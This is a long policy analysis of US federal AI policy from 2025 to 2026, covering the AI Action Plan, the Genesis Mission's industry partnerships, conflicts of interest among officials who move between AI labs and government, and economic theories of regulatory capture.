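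The Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages that combine chips, models and software. Two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, began preparing to offer credit and insurance for these sales, though by late August neither had publicly committed money to a selected package. If they do, part of the government will have a financial interest in American AI selling well abroad. A federal loan to a foreign buyer could go bad if the government later restricted the model the buyer was paying for.

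Under one of the plan's purchasing items, the government should buy only from developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The administration was thus willing to use its position as a customer to shape the models' political content. The plan does not similarly require developers to have tested their models for dangerous abilities before the government buys from them.

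### Looser oversight

The Federal Trade Commission is one of the few federal bodies that can already impose legally binding orders on an AI lab. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended a review of every investigation the commission had begun under Biden, to make sure that none advanced a legal theory that would "unduly burden AI innovation". It also recommended that officials review finished cases, including final orders and consent decrees (settlements that a company must obey), and "seek to modify or set-aside" any that placed an undue burden on AI.

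Nearly all enforcement burdens a company, so nobody can call a burden undue without comparing it with the harm that the commission was trying to prevent. The recommendation uses the word "unduly" but mentions only the burden. A new administration may reasonably drop weak cases, and an overstretched legal theory can frighten companies that have done nothing wrong, but the commission could have dropped weak cases on their merits, with no special test for AI.

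The AI Action Plan's language on state laws is milder than its reputation. In the introductory passage, the White House said that AI-related federal money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules. The recommendation itself is narrower, covering only discretionary AI-related funding and limiting it only if a state's rules might make that funding less effective. The White House also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it defined neither "prudent" nor "burdensome", leaving much to the judgment of the budget officials who would apply the policy. An executive order in December 2025 set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge, and the Justice Department created a task force to challenge them in court.

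In the request for information, Kratsios's office asked businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. Companies that dislike a rule have a clear reason to respond, while the people it protects may not know it exists. As the plan framed it, the request did not cover where new rules were needed.

The Wilson Center found that agencies made the most progress where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. This probably favours deregulation, because an agency can start a review of its rules by publishing a notice, and can sometimes withdraw one the same way, while a serious testing programme needs specialist staff, a budget and access to the labs' models.

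### Capacity to oversee

The plan's safety measures are better than critics of its deregulation might expect. The White House acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to trust where lives are at stake. It recommended a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on three problems:

- interpretability, which means working out why a model produced a particular output
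- control, which means keeping an AI system within set limits
- robustness against people who try to make a model misbehave

The research group LawAI thought each of the plan's three actions on interpretability would probably help make frontier AI more secure. It also wrote that the government needs the personnel, expertise and authorities to guard against the most serious risks. The plan addresses personnel and expertise by recommending that agencies "prioritize the recruitment of leading AI researchers" and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, lead evaluations of frontier models. But the plan gives CAISI no new authority, so testing remains voluntary.

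A year later CAISI had an active testing programme, but the published evaluations that the Wilson Center lists are all of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These evaluations may be useful, particularly to American companies thinking of adopting one of the models, but the public learns nothing from them about the models that federal agencies use. The audit also found no public record of how agencies had used the results.

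The White House took a much firmer line on DNA synthesis. Commercial suppliers that screen orders and customers can catch someone trying to buy the genetic material for a dangerous virus. The plan would "require" every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that screen, and it calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

The administration wanted enforceable rules for companies that manufacture DNA but voluntary cooperation on AI models, even though a model that helps someone design a virus and a company that makes the DNA are parts of the same risk. The difference is partly a matter of convenience, because the government can attach conditions to research grants, and most labs' income does not come from grants. However, it could also attach conditions to its AI contracts and partnerships. It has not yet delivered the DNA rule. The auditors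 found that a 2024 framework, which relies on suppliers to attest that they screen, was still in force.

### How the Genesis Mission works

The largest science partnership began four months after the plan. In an executive order of 24 November, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), Trump directed the Energy Department to build a single platform that joins its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models. The models would help scientists form hypotheses, run simulations and automate experiments. Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

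The government ran the Manhattan Project and owned what it produced, but for the Genesis Mission it is relying heavily on private companies that already have the most capable models and keep them as commercial products.

POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* describes the 26 research challenges that the department published in February 2026. Ten concern nuclear systems, including civilian reactors and the modernisation of the nuclear-weapons complex. The targets include halving the time it takes to deploy a nuclear plant and making decisions on connecting projects to the electricity grid up to 100 times faster. AI companies would benefit from this as much as anyone, since they are looking for power for their data centres. Households and factories need power too, so the public and private aims overlap.

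Companies can take part in several ways, and the terms differ:

| Arrangement | What the company gives | What it receives | Who pays | Who controls the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandums of December 2025 | A statement of interest in working together | A route into joint projects | No sums announced | Left to later agreements |
| Genesis Mission Consortium | AI tools, model access and computing credits | Coordinated access to federal supercomputers, data and research facilities | Companies cover their own pledges | Energy Department policies and individual agreements |
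| Research awards | Expertise and technology for a joint team | A place in a federally funded project | Energy Department | Energy Department policies and individual agreements |

Twenty-four organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the memorandums, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). The memorandums are non-binding, and some signatories had only answered a request for information. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) says the purpose of its own memorandum is to "explore opportunities" for further work. Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, met department officials at the time, and FedScoop quoted the company's hope that more researchers at the national laboratories would use its models.

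The Department of Energy set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 under an outside administrator, TechWerx. Members run working groups on subjects such as how to build and validate AI models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium*. The consortium also helps members find partners and tells them about funding opportunities. By late November it had about 70 members, up from about 40 in July.

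Some of the research awards also formally involve industry. Large teams applying for a $293 million funding call had to include a private-sector partner, Wilkinson reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits among the participants in the first 278 awards. These were companies of all kinds, so the figure does not show how much of the money reached a frontier lab. By October the Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first-year group, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

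### Who owns the discoveries

If a lab's model proposes a new battery material, a federal robot laboratory makes it, and a government scientist works out why it performs well, the lab, the government and perhaps the scientist's team could all claim some credit for the invention. Trump's order leaves such claims to the energy secretary, who must set "clear policies" on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use. The order expressly includes inventions from AI-directed experiments.

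The order describes the federal government's scientific datasets as the largest collection in the world. A lab that could train its next commercial model on them would gain something its competitors could not easily buy. The order requires data-use and model-sharing agreements, vetting of outside users, and compliance with rules on privacy, classification and exports. It also requires partnerships to "maximize public benefit". Whether they do will depend on the agreements, which could require a company to delete the data after one project or let it keep whatever its model had learned.

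Outsiders may find this hard to check. The energy secretary must report to the president every year on the partnerships, including any commercial products that come out of them, but the order does not require anyone to publish the report.

As one sensible precaution, the department says that products made for the mission will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that they should not depend on one company's technology. If that holds in practice, the government could replace a lab without rebuilding the platform. Scientists may find it harder to switch, especially after years of learning what a particular model is good at.

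### Who depends on whom

In October 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1 billion and $500 million, OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. The three frontier labs together account for about a fifth of the total.

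In science, the labs are partly acting as patrons of the government. OpenAI's pledge happens to equal the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon contract and is about 100 times what the Pentagon had publicly committed to pay under it.

The dollar figures need some caution because the pledges are credits and tools, not cash. According to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, the White House fact sheet did not explain how the companies had valued their pledges or over what period they would deliver them. A company that values credits at its normal selling price will usually spend less than that to provide them. Amazon's $50 million in cloud credits runs over three years, and researchers will apply them to existing contracts. Like the labs' near-free deals with civilian agencies, such credits may win paying customers later.

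Most of the money committed to the Genesis Mission is still public. The Department of Energy began with more than $320 million in December 2025 (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put the commitments of more than 15 agencies at over $5 billion, about twice what industry has promised.

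However, Congress has been less generous than the administration hoped. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion budget request for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said that partnerships were important because the mission was "limited by funding."

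A shortage like this matters for regulatory independence because an agency that gets less than it needs from Congress values the labs' free computing more and has more to lose from a public quarrel with them. The Energy Department has no general power over AI models, so its reluctance to quarrel with the labs would have little direct effect. The White House science office is a more worrying case. Kratsios leads the mission for the whole government, and his office hosted the summit where the companies' pledges were announced and ran the inquiry into which AI regulations to remove. None of this shows that a company got a softer policy in return for its credits, and Kratsios had favoured light regulation long before October 2026. Still, one small office both benefits from the labs' generosity and helps decide how much the government should ask of them.

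The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Brookings wrote in May that this had effectively ended the company's federal work outside the Pentagon as well. But in October the White House announced Anthropic's $150 million pledge. Either the break was less complete than it looked or the civilian relationship recovered quickly. One part of the government was still willing to work with a company that another part had excluded, which suggests that a lab can be punished despite a science partnership and that the partnership doesn't automatically end when the lab is punished.

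Some partnerships also help people outside the government and the labs. The National Science Foundation runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives university researchers computing power, data and models they could not otherwise afford. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors supply these resources. According to the Wilson Center, the program has supported more than 600 research teams. Any of those teams that study AI models can publish criticism of a lab more freely than an official who manages a partnership with it, although they too rely partly on equipment from companies.

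### Federal land and federal shares

The government is also moving to lease federal land for AI data centres. The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites on its land in April 2025, before the Action Plan, and later chose four for a first round. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, selected the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina, where Amentum would develop a data centre with its own power supply.

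A frontier lab would benefit from such a site mainly as a customer of the developer. The government contributes the land, and secure sites with room for a power plant are scarce. By late August 2026 the government and the developer had no final lease, and the project still needed permits and safety reviews, so the arrangement has not yet made any party dependent on another.

None of these arrangements gives the government shares in a frontier lab, whereas the Intel deal, a month after the Action Plan, gave it shares in Intel. The plan had directed the office that subsidises chipmaking to seek "a strong return on investment for the American taxpayer". In the science partnerships, the public's return would come as discoveries and cheaper tools. The unfinished rules on who owns inventions therefore matter more, since they will determine much of what taxpayers receive for the use of their data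 and laboratories.

### The hard case of nuclear and biological risks

Testing models for weapons risks is the hardest form of cooperation to judge. A lab needs to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but it cannot properly find out alone because much of the information that would make an answer dangerous is classified. Government weapons scientists can recognise a dangerous answer, but they cannot test an unreleased model unless the lab gives them access. The Action Plan therefore recommends that CAISI test models with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

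The lab learns which answers its safeguards should block, and it gains credibility because it can tell customers and legislators that federal experts have examined its model. The government learns what the model can do, possibly before anyone else does. The White House also wanted this knowledge because, it said, dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

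Officials who have helped to secure a model have reasons to avoid criticising it later, both as promoters and as research partners. Secrecy makes this worse. The government has good reason to classify the details of tests for nuclear risks, but outsiders then cannot tell whether officials tested the model thoroughly or avoided criticising it.

Refusing to cooperate would leave the government unaware of the risk and the lab guessing at its safeguards, which is worse on almost any view of regulation. In at least one case, a restriction swiftly followed information from a lab's partners. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's own partners reported the ways around its models' safeguards before the June 2026 export order. The Commerce Department could act on the warning because it had, or claimed, the legal power to do so.

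The value of joint testing depends heavily on what happens after a bad result. If an agency can require a fix or delay a release, what it learns from the lab makes it a better regulator. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, the lab decides which problems to fix and still keeps the credibility it gained by working with the government. An agency that can insist on seeing the next model also has less reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

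The government also needs testers who know enough to correct a lab's own engineers. The plan's call to recruit leading AI researchers would help, but many people with the necessary experience already work for the labs.

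## Officials who move between the labs and government

Some of the testers the government needs will have to come from the labs, and some will later return to them. A person who comes from industry brings its outlook, friendships there, and sometimes stock in its companies. An official who expects to leave for a lab has a future salary at stake. Someone who holds a company job and a government post at the same time can gain from a policy they help write.

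Moving between a lab and government is not in itself evidence of misconduct. Former executives often know things that career officials don't, and a lab that hires a former defence official may simply want to understand its customer.

### What the law forbids

The main rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It bars officials from working "personally and substantially" on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a business partner, an outside employer or any company with which they are discussing a job. An official in job talks with OpenAI therefore cannot work on OpenAI's contract.

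A "particular matter" can be a contract with one company or a regulation aimed at one industry, but not broad policy that affects many different groups. An official with AI investments may therefore be free to help write a national technology strategy, but not to choose which lab wins an award.

Officials whose investments create a conflict can sell them, recuse themselves from the matter or get a waiver. The authority that appointed the official can grant a waiver only if it finds that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the official's work. For White House staff, that authority is the White House, which usually wanted to hire them.

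| Rule | Whom it covers | What it forbids | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest statute | All civilian officials, including temporary ones | Work on a particular matter that affects one's own finances | Broad policy work, and anything a waiver covers |
| Ban on private pay for government work | Regular officials | Taking a company salary for doing a government job | Temporary officials may keep their company pay |
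| Post-employment statute | Former officials | Lobbying the government, ever, on a contract or case they worked on; for senior officials, also lobbying their old agency for a year | Taking the job, and advising the new employer privately |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Officials with key roles in contracts above $10 million | Taking pay from that contractor for a year | Working for its competitors |

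The temporary officials in the table are "special government employees", a category Congress created so that agencies could borrow outside experts for up to 130 days' work in any 365. According to a letter eight lawmakers sent to one such official, David Sacks, the government's ethics office counts any day on which the person is paid or does more than trivial work (Senator Warren's office, 2025).

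Presidents can add stricter rules. Biden made his appointees pledge to stay out of matters involving a former employer for two years. Trump revoked that pledge on his first day back in office, in the same order that ended Biden's AI rules. The general ethics regulations still impose a weaker, one-year restriction.

### David Sacks and his waivers

Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from the start of the term while remaining a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that the role had been scaled back because he did not want to give up Craft or take a full-time post that needed Senate confirmation. According to Fortune (2024), he did not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but he did have to recuse himself from conflicts of interest.

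In March 2025 the White House gave David Sacks two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The New York Times reported in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) that, according to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his assets in both fields. The sales included his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, Michigan Public reported in *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The Times counted 708 technology investments, 449 of them linked to AI, and Gizmodo repeated that count.

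Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked any rigorous analysis. In her view, the waivers gave him advance assurance that nobody would prosecute him for acts that would normally break the criminal statute. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

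Both of them could be right about the facts, because an official can give up a fortune to take a job and still hold investments that his decisions will affect. The Office of Government Ethics is a better check than the White House alone, but outsiders can learn from its approval only that it accepted the reasoning, and the waiver standard leaves a lot to judgment.

*AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a July 2026 profile by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, lists the defence contractor Anduril and the coding company Replit among Craft's investments. Replit builds its product on models it buys from frontier labs, so it would gain from cheap models and a growing market whichever lab did best. Having sold xAI but kept these investments, Sacks had more reason to want light regulation of AI in general than to favour one developer. That broad interest is harder to police than a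 stake in a single bidder, because almost every decision an AI adviser makes could affect it and he cannot recuse himself from all of them.

The December 2025 order against state AI laws is the clearest case. Sacks had pressed for it several times before Trump agreed, and OpenAI, Google and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. But Sacks might well have wanted the order even if he had owned no shares. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a leading opponent of Sacks's policies, told NPR that he was less concerned about the conflicts of interest than about Sacks's judgment. If Bannon is right, a stricter waiver would have changed little, because Sacks would have held the same opinions even after selling every share.

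In their letter, the lawmakers raised a narrower complaint, about the number of days Sacks had worked. If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached his 130-day limit on 25 July 2025. Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley, and the White House said it counted only days when he did government work. He could have stayed within the limit, since 130 days is exactly half the working days in a year, but only if he did almost no government work, including email, on the other half, and nobody outside the White House could check that.

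Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had run out, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he co-chairs. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) had named the council's first members a day earlier. Sacks said he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI policy framework. He can only make recommendations on the council, and the law has a separate waiver test for advisory committee members, based on whether the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict of interest.

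### Executives with two jobs

Before Sacks, Eric Schmidt also advised the government on technology while working in the industry. He chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016, when he was also executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2025 Elon Musk ran Trump's cost-cutting effort as a special government employee while he controlled xAI. He left the government at the end of May, about six weeks before the Pentagon announced xAI's contract. Musk's role was the most direct overlap between a frontier lab and the government so far, though his official brief was federal spending and staffing rather than AI policy.

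The US Army has made a programme out of holding two jobs. On 13 June 2025, the month in which OpenAI won its Pentagon contract, it swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) named them:

- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, an adviser at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and formerly OpenAI's chief research officer
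- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir

The Army wanted part-time advisers who could keep their careers. A year later it credited the group with influencing its work on munitions supply chains, investment in its own arms factories, and early strategies for autonomous systems and defence against drones. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) introduced three more officers, none of them from a frontier lab. They came from Cloudflare, Sutter Hill Ventures and Reddit's former management.

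Section 208 also applies to reserve officers, so Weil could not lawfully have advised the Army on buying from OpenAI without a waiver. Drone strategy is a less clear-cut case, because advice on what autonomous systems the Army needs may shape what it buys years later, when nobody will be able to tell which advice helped which company. The executives also learn how generals think about their problems, which is useful to a firm that hopes to sell to the Army.

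Weil's other work shows how easily government and company roles can overlap. About six months after joining the Army Reserve, he represented OpenAI when it met Energy Department officials about the Genesis Mission. The conflict-of-interest rules apply to each matter separately, so they would probably allow this.

The Army gets expertise it could not easily hire, because it cannot match a chief technology officer's pay and used to need more than 18 months to bring in a specialist directly as an officer. It has since cut that time to about six months. A part-time adviser with a declared employer is also easier to monitor than an informal one.

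### From industry into full-time posts

Officials who give up their company jobs have simpler conflicts of interest, but they may still own shares. Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. He returned to government in 2025 to direct the White House science office.

Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the firms that lobbied against state AI laws, and helped shape the AI Action Plan as an adviser. He left at the end of June 2026 to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). He did not move to a lab, and whether his new role gives the labs any influence over him depends mainly on who funds the institution.

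Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, took over the Pentagon's research and engineering branch in May 2025, and his job includes managing its dealings with AI companies. He also owned part of one. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* sets out the dates from his ethics filings:

- In March 2025 he disclosed a stake in xAI worth between $500,000 and $1 million.
- In July the Pentagon chose xAI as one of its four frontier suppliers.
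- On 18 December he received a certificate of divestiture, which lets an official who sells an asset to avoid a conflict postpone the tax on the gain.
- On 22 December the Pentagon agreed to put xAI's models on its GenAI.mil platform.
- On 9 January 2026 he sold the stake for between $5 million and $25 million.

News reports put his gain at $24 million, which is close to the most it could have been. Officials report values in wide bands, so his filings are also consistent with a gain of only $4 million. Even $4 million is a large gain on a holding he kept for about seven months while in the post.

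The Pentagon says that Michael followed the rules. That depends on whether he personally worked on either xAI deal, since the law lets an official own shares while colleagues handle the contract. The filings record when he sold his shares, but not what part he had in the two deals. Still, the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by having him sell before December's agreement or by publishing a recusal.

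His later conduct does not seem soft on AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported on his leading role in the dispute with Anthropic, an xAI competitor, though he had sold his shares before the Pentagon designated Anthropic in March. He now also sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he threatened to use tools such as export controls against labs that do not work with the government. A background in industry evidently does not make an official lenient, although he wants to punish labs for refusing to cooperate with the government rather than for being unsafe.

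Officials from outside the industry can lack expertise. Sean Cairncross had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee and had little cybersecurity experience when he became national cyber director. He helped lead the response to Anthropic's Mythos model, and at times he clashed with industry and colleagues over how to increase oversight of the leading models. The administration replaced him in November 2026. Trump thought he lacked the credentials, one person familiar with the decision said, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. On the day Cairncross was replaced, senators questioned Michael LoSapio, a Palantir security officer whom Trump had chosen to run the federal cybersecurity agency. LoSapio presumably knows the field, but he would come from a company that sells software to the government, including access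 to frontier models.

### From government to the labs

Caroline Zier spent more than 15 years in defence policy and was deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary under Biden. She now leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July 2026 the company published principles that rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Someone who has seen how the Pentagon makes decisions can help a company write limits that will work in practice, and can use the same knowledge to help it sell to the Pentagon.

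Paul Nakasone, the retired general who led the National Security Agency until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology on Biden's National Security Council, to lead its national security policy. It also hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

Kelly's move comes closest to the traditional worry about regulators joining companies they regulated. Her institute signed a testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, and she joined the company in 2025. However, the institute could not order Anthropic to do anything, so she had no enforcement decision to trade for a job. At Anthropic she also worked on socially useful applications of AI, which is quite different from lobbying.

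Anthropic's hires do not seem to have protected it much. Within about a year, the Pentagon was treating the company as a security risk. Knowledge of how a department works stays useful longer than contacts made in one administration, which may help little in the next and can even hurt a company if the new officials associate its staff with their predecessors.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

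Economists have two rival explanations of how the hope of a private job affects an official. One is that the official does favours for companies that might hire them, or at least avoids making enemies. The other is that the official tries to demonstrate their skill. A government lawyer who wins hard cases against banks shows every bank that she would be useful on its side, so ambition makes her tougher.

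Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, mostly fit the second explanation. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tracked the careers of 336 SEC lawyers across 284 civil cases about false accounting, brought between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by how much of the losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal charges followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, lawyers who later went to private law firms had been more aggressive, with signs of leniency only in some subgroups. This may be because able lawyers both win more and get better offers, so the job market need not have made anyone tougher.

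Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, compared patent examiners' decisions on applications from firms that later hired them with their decisions on other applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them but didn't. The leniency was associated with lower-quality patents, measured by how often later patents cited them. This counts against the innocent explanation that examiners join firms whose work they rightly admire, since those firms' patents should then have been good ones.

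The difference probably comes from who can see the official's work. An SEC lawyer litigates in public against a skilled opponent, so future employers can see how well she does it. A patent examiner works alone on a technical file, and if he is too generous, the applicant benefits at once and hardly anyone else notices.

A third possibility, from research on bank supervisors, is that people go into regulation partly to learn complicated rules, which they can later explain to a bank for a higher salary. That would give officials a reason to favour complicated rules, whether or not the public gains from them. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) suggests this explanation after using a large collection of CVs to trace moves between banks and their regulators. Moves in both directions rose when enforcement was intense, whereas one would expect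 more supervisors to leave when it was slack if they were trading leniency for jobs. The evidence is about when people moved, so it cannot rule out a favour in any single case.

### What carries over to AI

The economists studied how officials behave when they might leave government, but in most of the prominent AI cases, including those of Sacks, Krishnan, Kratsios and Michael, the official came into government from industry. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a former investor will favour the industry he came from. They are more useful for understanding the government's testers and contract officials.

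The comparison with the SEC and the patent office is loose. An SEC lawyer can bring a case and a patent examiner can refuse an application, but few federal officials have any such power over a frontier lab. An official who wanted to please OpenAI would rarely have a penalty to reduce, but might leave an audit right out of a contract, soften a paragraph in a test report, or fail to propose a rule. Researchers would struggle to measure any of these, because they would have to know what an official with less of a stake would have done.

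The lack of binding rules also weakens the argument that ambition will make officials tough. Banks and law firms pay for people who know how to enforce the rules because breaking them is expensive. A lab that faces few federal rules has less use for that skill and more use for someone who knows how the Pentagon buys software. If Congress passed a demanding law on testing, the labs would need experts in it, and officials could better demonstrate their abilities by enforcing it strictly.

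CAISI's testers probably resemble patent examiners more than SEC lawyers. They are technical specialists who judge companies' products, often in private, and those companies are among the best employers in their field. But there are very few frontier labs, so a tester who offends OpenAI loses a much larger part of the job market than a patent examiner who offends one firm. The labs are also fierce rivals, however, and a tester who finds a serious flaw in one lab's model may become very attractive to another.

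The patent results suggest a limit to the usual remedies. Banning officials from working for companies they have dealt with stops those companies from rewarding them, but does much less to prevent leniency towards every possible employer, most of whom will never make an offer. Having two people review each test, one of them with no plans to join the industry, would address this leniency more directly, as would publishing the test results. Paying testers more would also help, since officials who can afford to stay worry less about their next job.

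None of this can be tested properly without records of who worked on which decision. Sacks's day count and the matters Michael stayed away from were never made public. That may change, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate ties between the White House and the industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The most useful records they could request are the waivers, the recusals and the dates of job talks, matched to the decisions each official took part in.

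## What regulatory independence is and how patronage can weaken it

Conflict-of-interest rules deal with individual officials. But a regulator can lose its independence even if everyone in it is honest and owns no shares, because the rest of the government wants the regulated firm to do well.

A regulator is independent if it can act against a firm without being stopped or punished by people with an interest in the firm's success. Those people include the firm's owners and lobbyists. When the government is the firm's patron, they also include officials: the commander whose staff use the product, the diplomat who has been selling it abroad, and often the president.

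A regulator's independence is always from someone in particular, so it may be able to ignore a company's lobbyists but not the senator who votes on its budget. Independence also differs from legal power. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, makes no enforcement decisions, so its independence depends on whether it can publish a bad result about an American model without losing funding, staff or access to the next model.

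### Independence on paper and in practice

A regulator's formal independence comes from legal protections covering who appoints and can dismiss its leaders, who sets its budget, and what it may do without permission. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has only some of these protections. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Heese, 2014) describes how politicians can influence it. The president chooses the commissioners with the Senate's consent, while Congress sets the budget and oversees the agency through several committees. The commissioners set enforcement priorities, authorise every enforcement action and can overrule their staff. The president can therefore affect investigations through the people he appoints, without contacting an investigator.

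Each formal protection can also fail in practice:

| What the law settles | How it can protect a regulator | How the protection can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Several politicians must agree on a leader | They agree on someone who shares the firm's outlook |
| Removal | A president needs a stated cause to dismiss a leader | The leader avoids decisions that would anger the president |
| Budget | Money arrives without yearly bargaining | The regulator still needs data or computing from the firm |
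| Legal powers | The regulator can demand records and impose penalties | It lacks experts who know which records to demand |

Conversely, an official with no protection may act freely because nobody powerful objects, or because she doesn't mind losing her job.

A regulator can be strict without being independent. The Commerce Department needed little independence to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, because the lab was already out of favour. An independent regulator may also study the evidence against a firm and decide to do nothing. The number of penalties a regulator imposes is therefore a poor measure of its independence. Its independence is easier to judge when the evidence of harm is strong and the government badly wants the firm to prosper.

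### Capture, political control and sincere belief

When an agency drops a rule that the labs disliked, the labs may have brought this about, which would be regulatory capture. The president may have ordered it for his own reasons, which would be political control. Or the officials may simply have believed that the rule did more harm than good. Clive Briault, a former UK regulator, drew a similar distinction in the title of his chapter for *Making Good Financial Regulation*: "Regulatory Capture, Political Dominance or Collective Intellectual Failure?"

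Capture and political control both reduce a regulator's independence. An official's sincere belief that regulation is a mistake does not, although the public may end up just as badly off. Limits on lobbying might prevent capture, and fixed terms of office might weaken a president's control, but an official who holds that belief would have to be persuaded by better evidence or replaced.

To separate the explanations, one has to ask whether the agency would have dropped the rule if the labs had said nothing, or if the president had not cared. Often nobody can say, as with Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which OpenAI, Google, the president and his adviser David Sacks all wanted.

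### Stigler's theory and what it takes to prove capture

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under and benefit most from it. He started from the fact that the state can coerce people and firms cannot. An industry that influences the state can use this power to get four things:

- subsidies
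- barriers to new competitors
- measures that hold back substitutes for its product or promote goods that people buy along with it
- fixed prices

Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers against new competitors over cash subsidies, because new firms would soon arrive to share any subsidy. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

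He also tested the idea on truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Across the 48 states, the limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, so that trucks competed less with railways. Texas and Louisiana made little effort to hide that their limits protected the railways. A truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, could carry 7,000 pounds, while one that served a single station could carry 14,000.

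The article became the standard reference on regulatory capture. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used that phrase in it. According to a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, the article was still worth reading but Stigler had overclaimed. His truck figures show that the rules matched the railways' interests, but they are much weaker evidence that regulation in general serves the industries it regulates.

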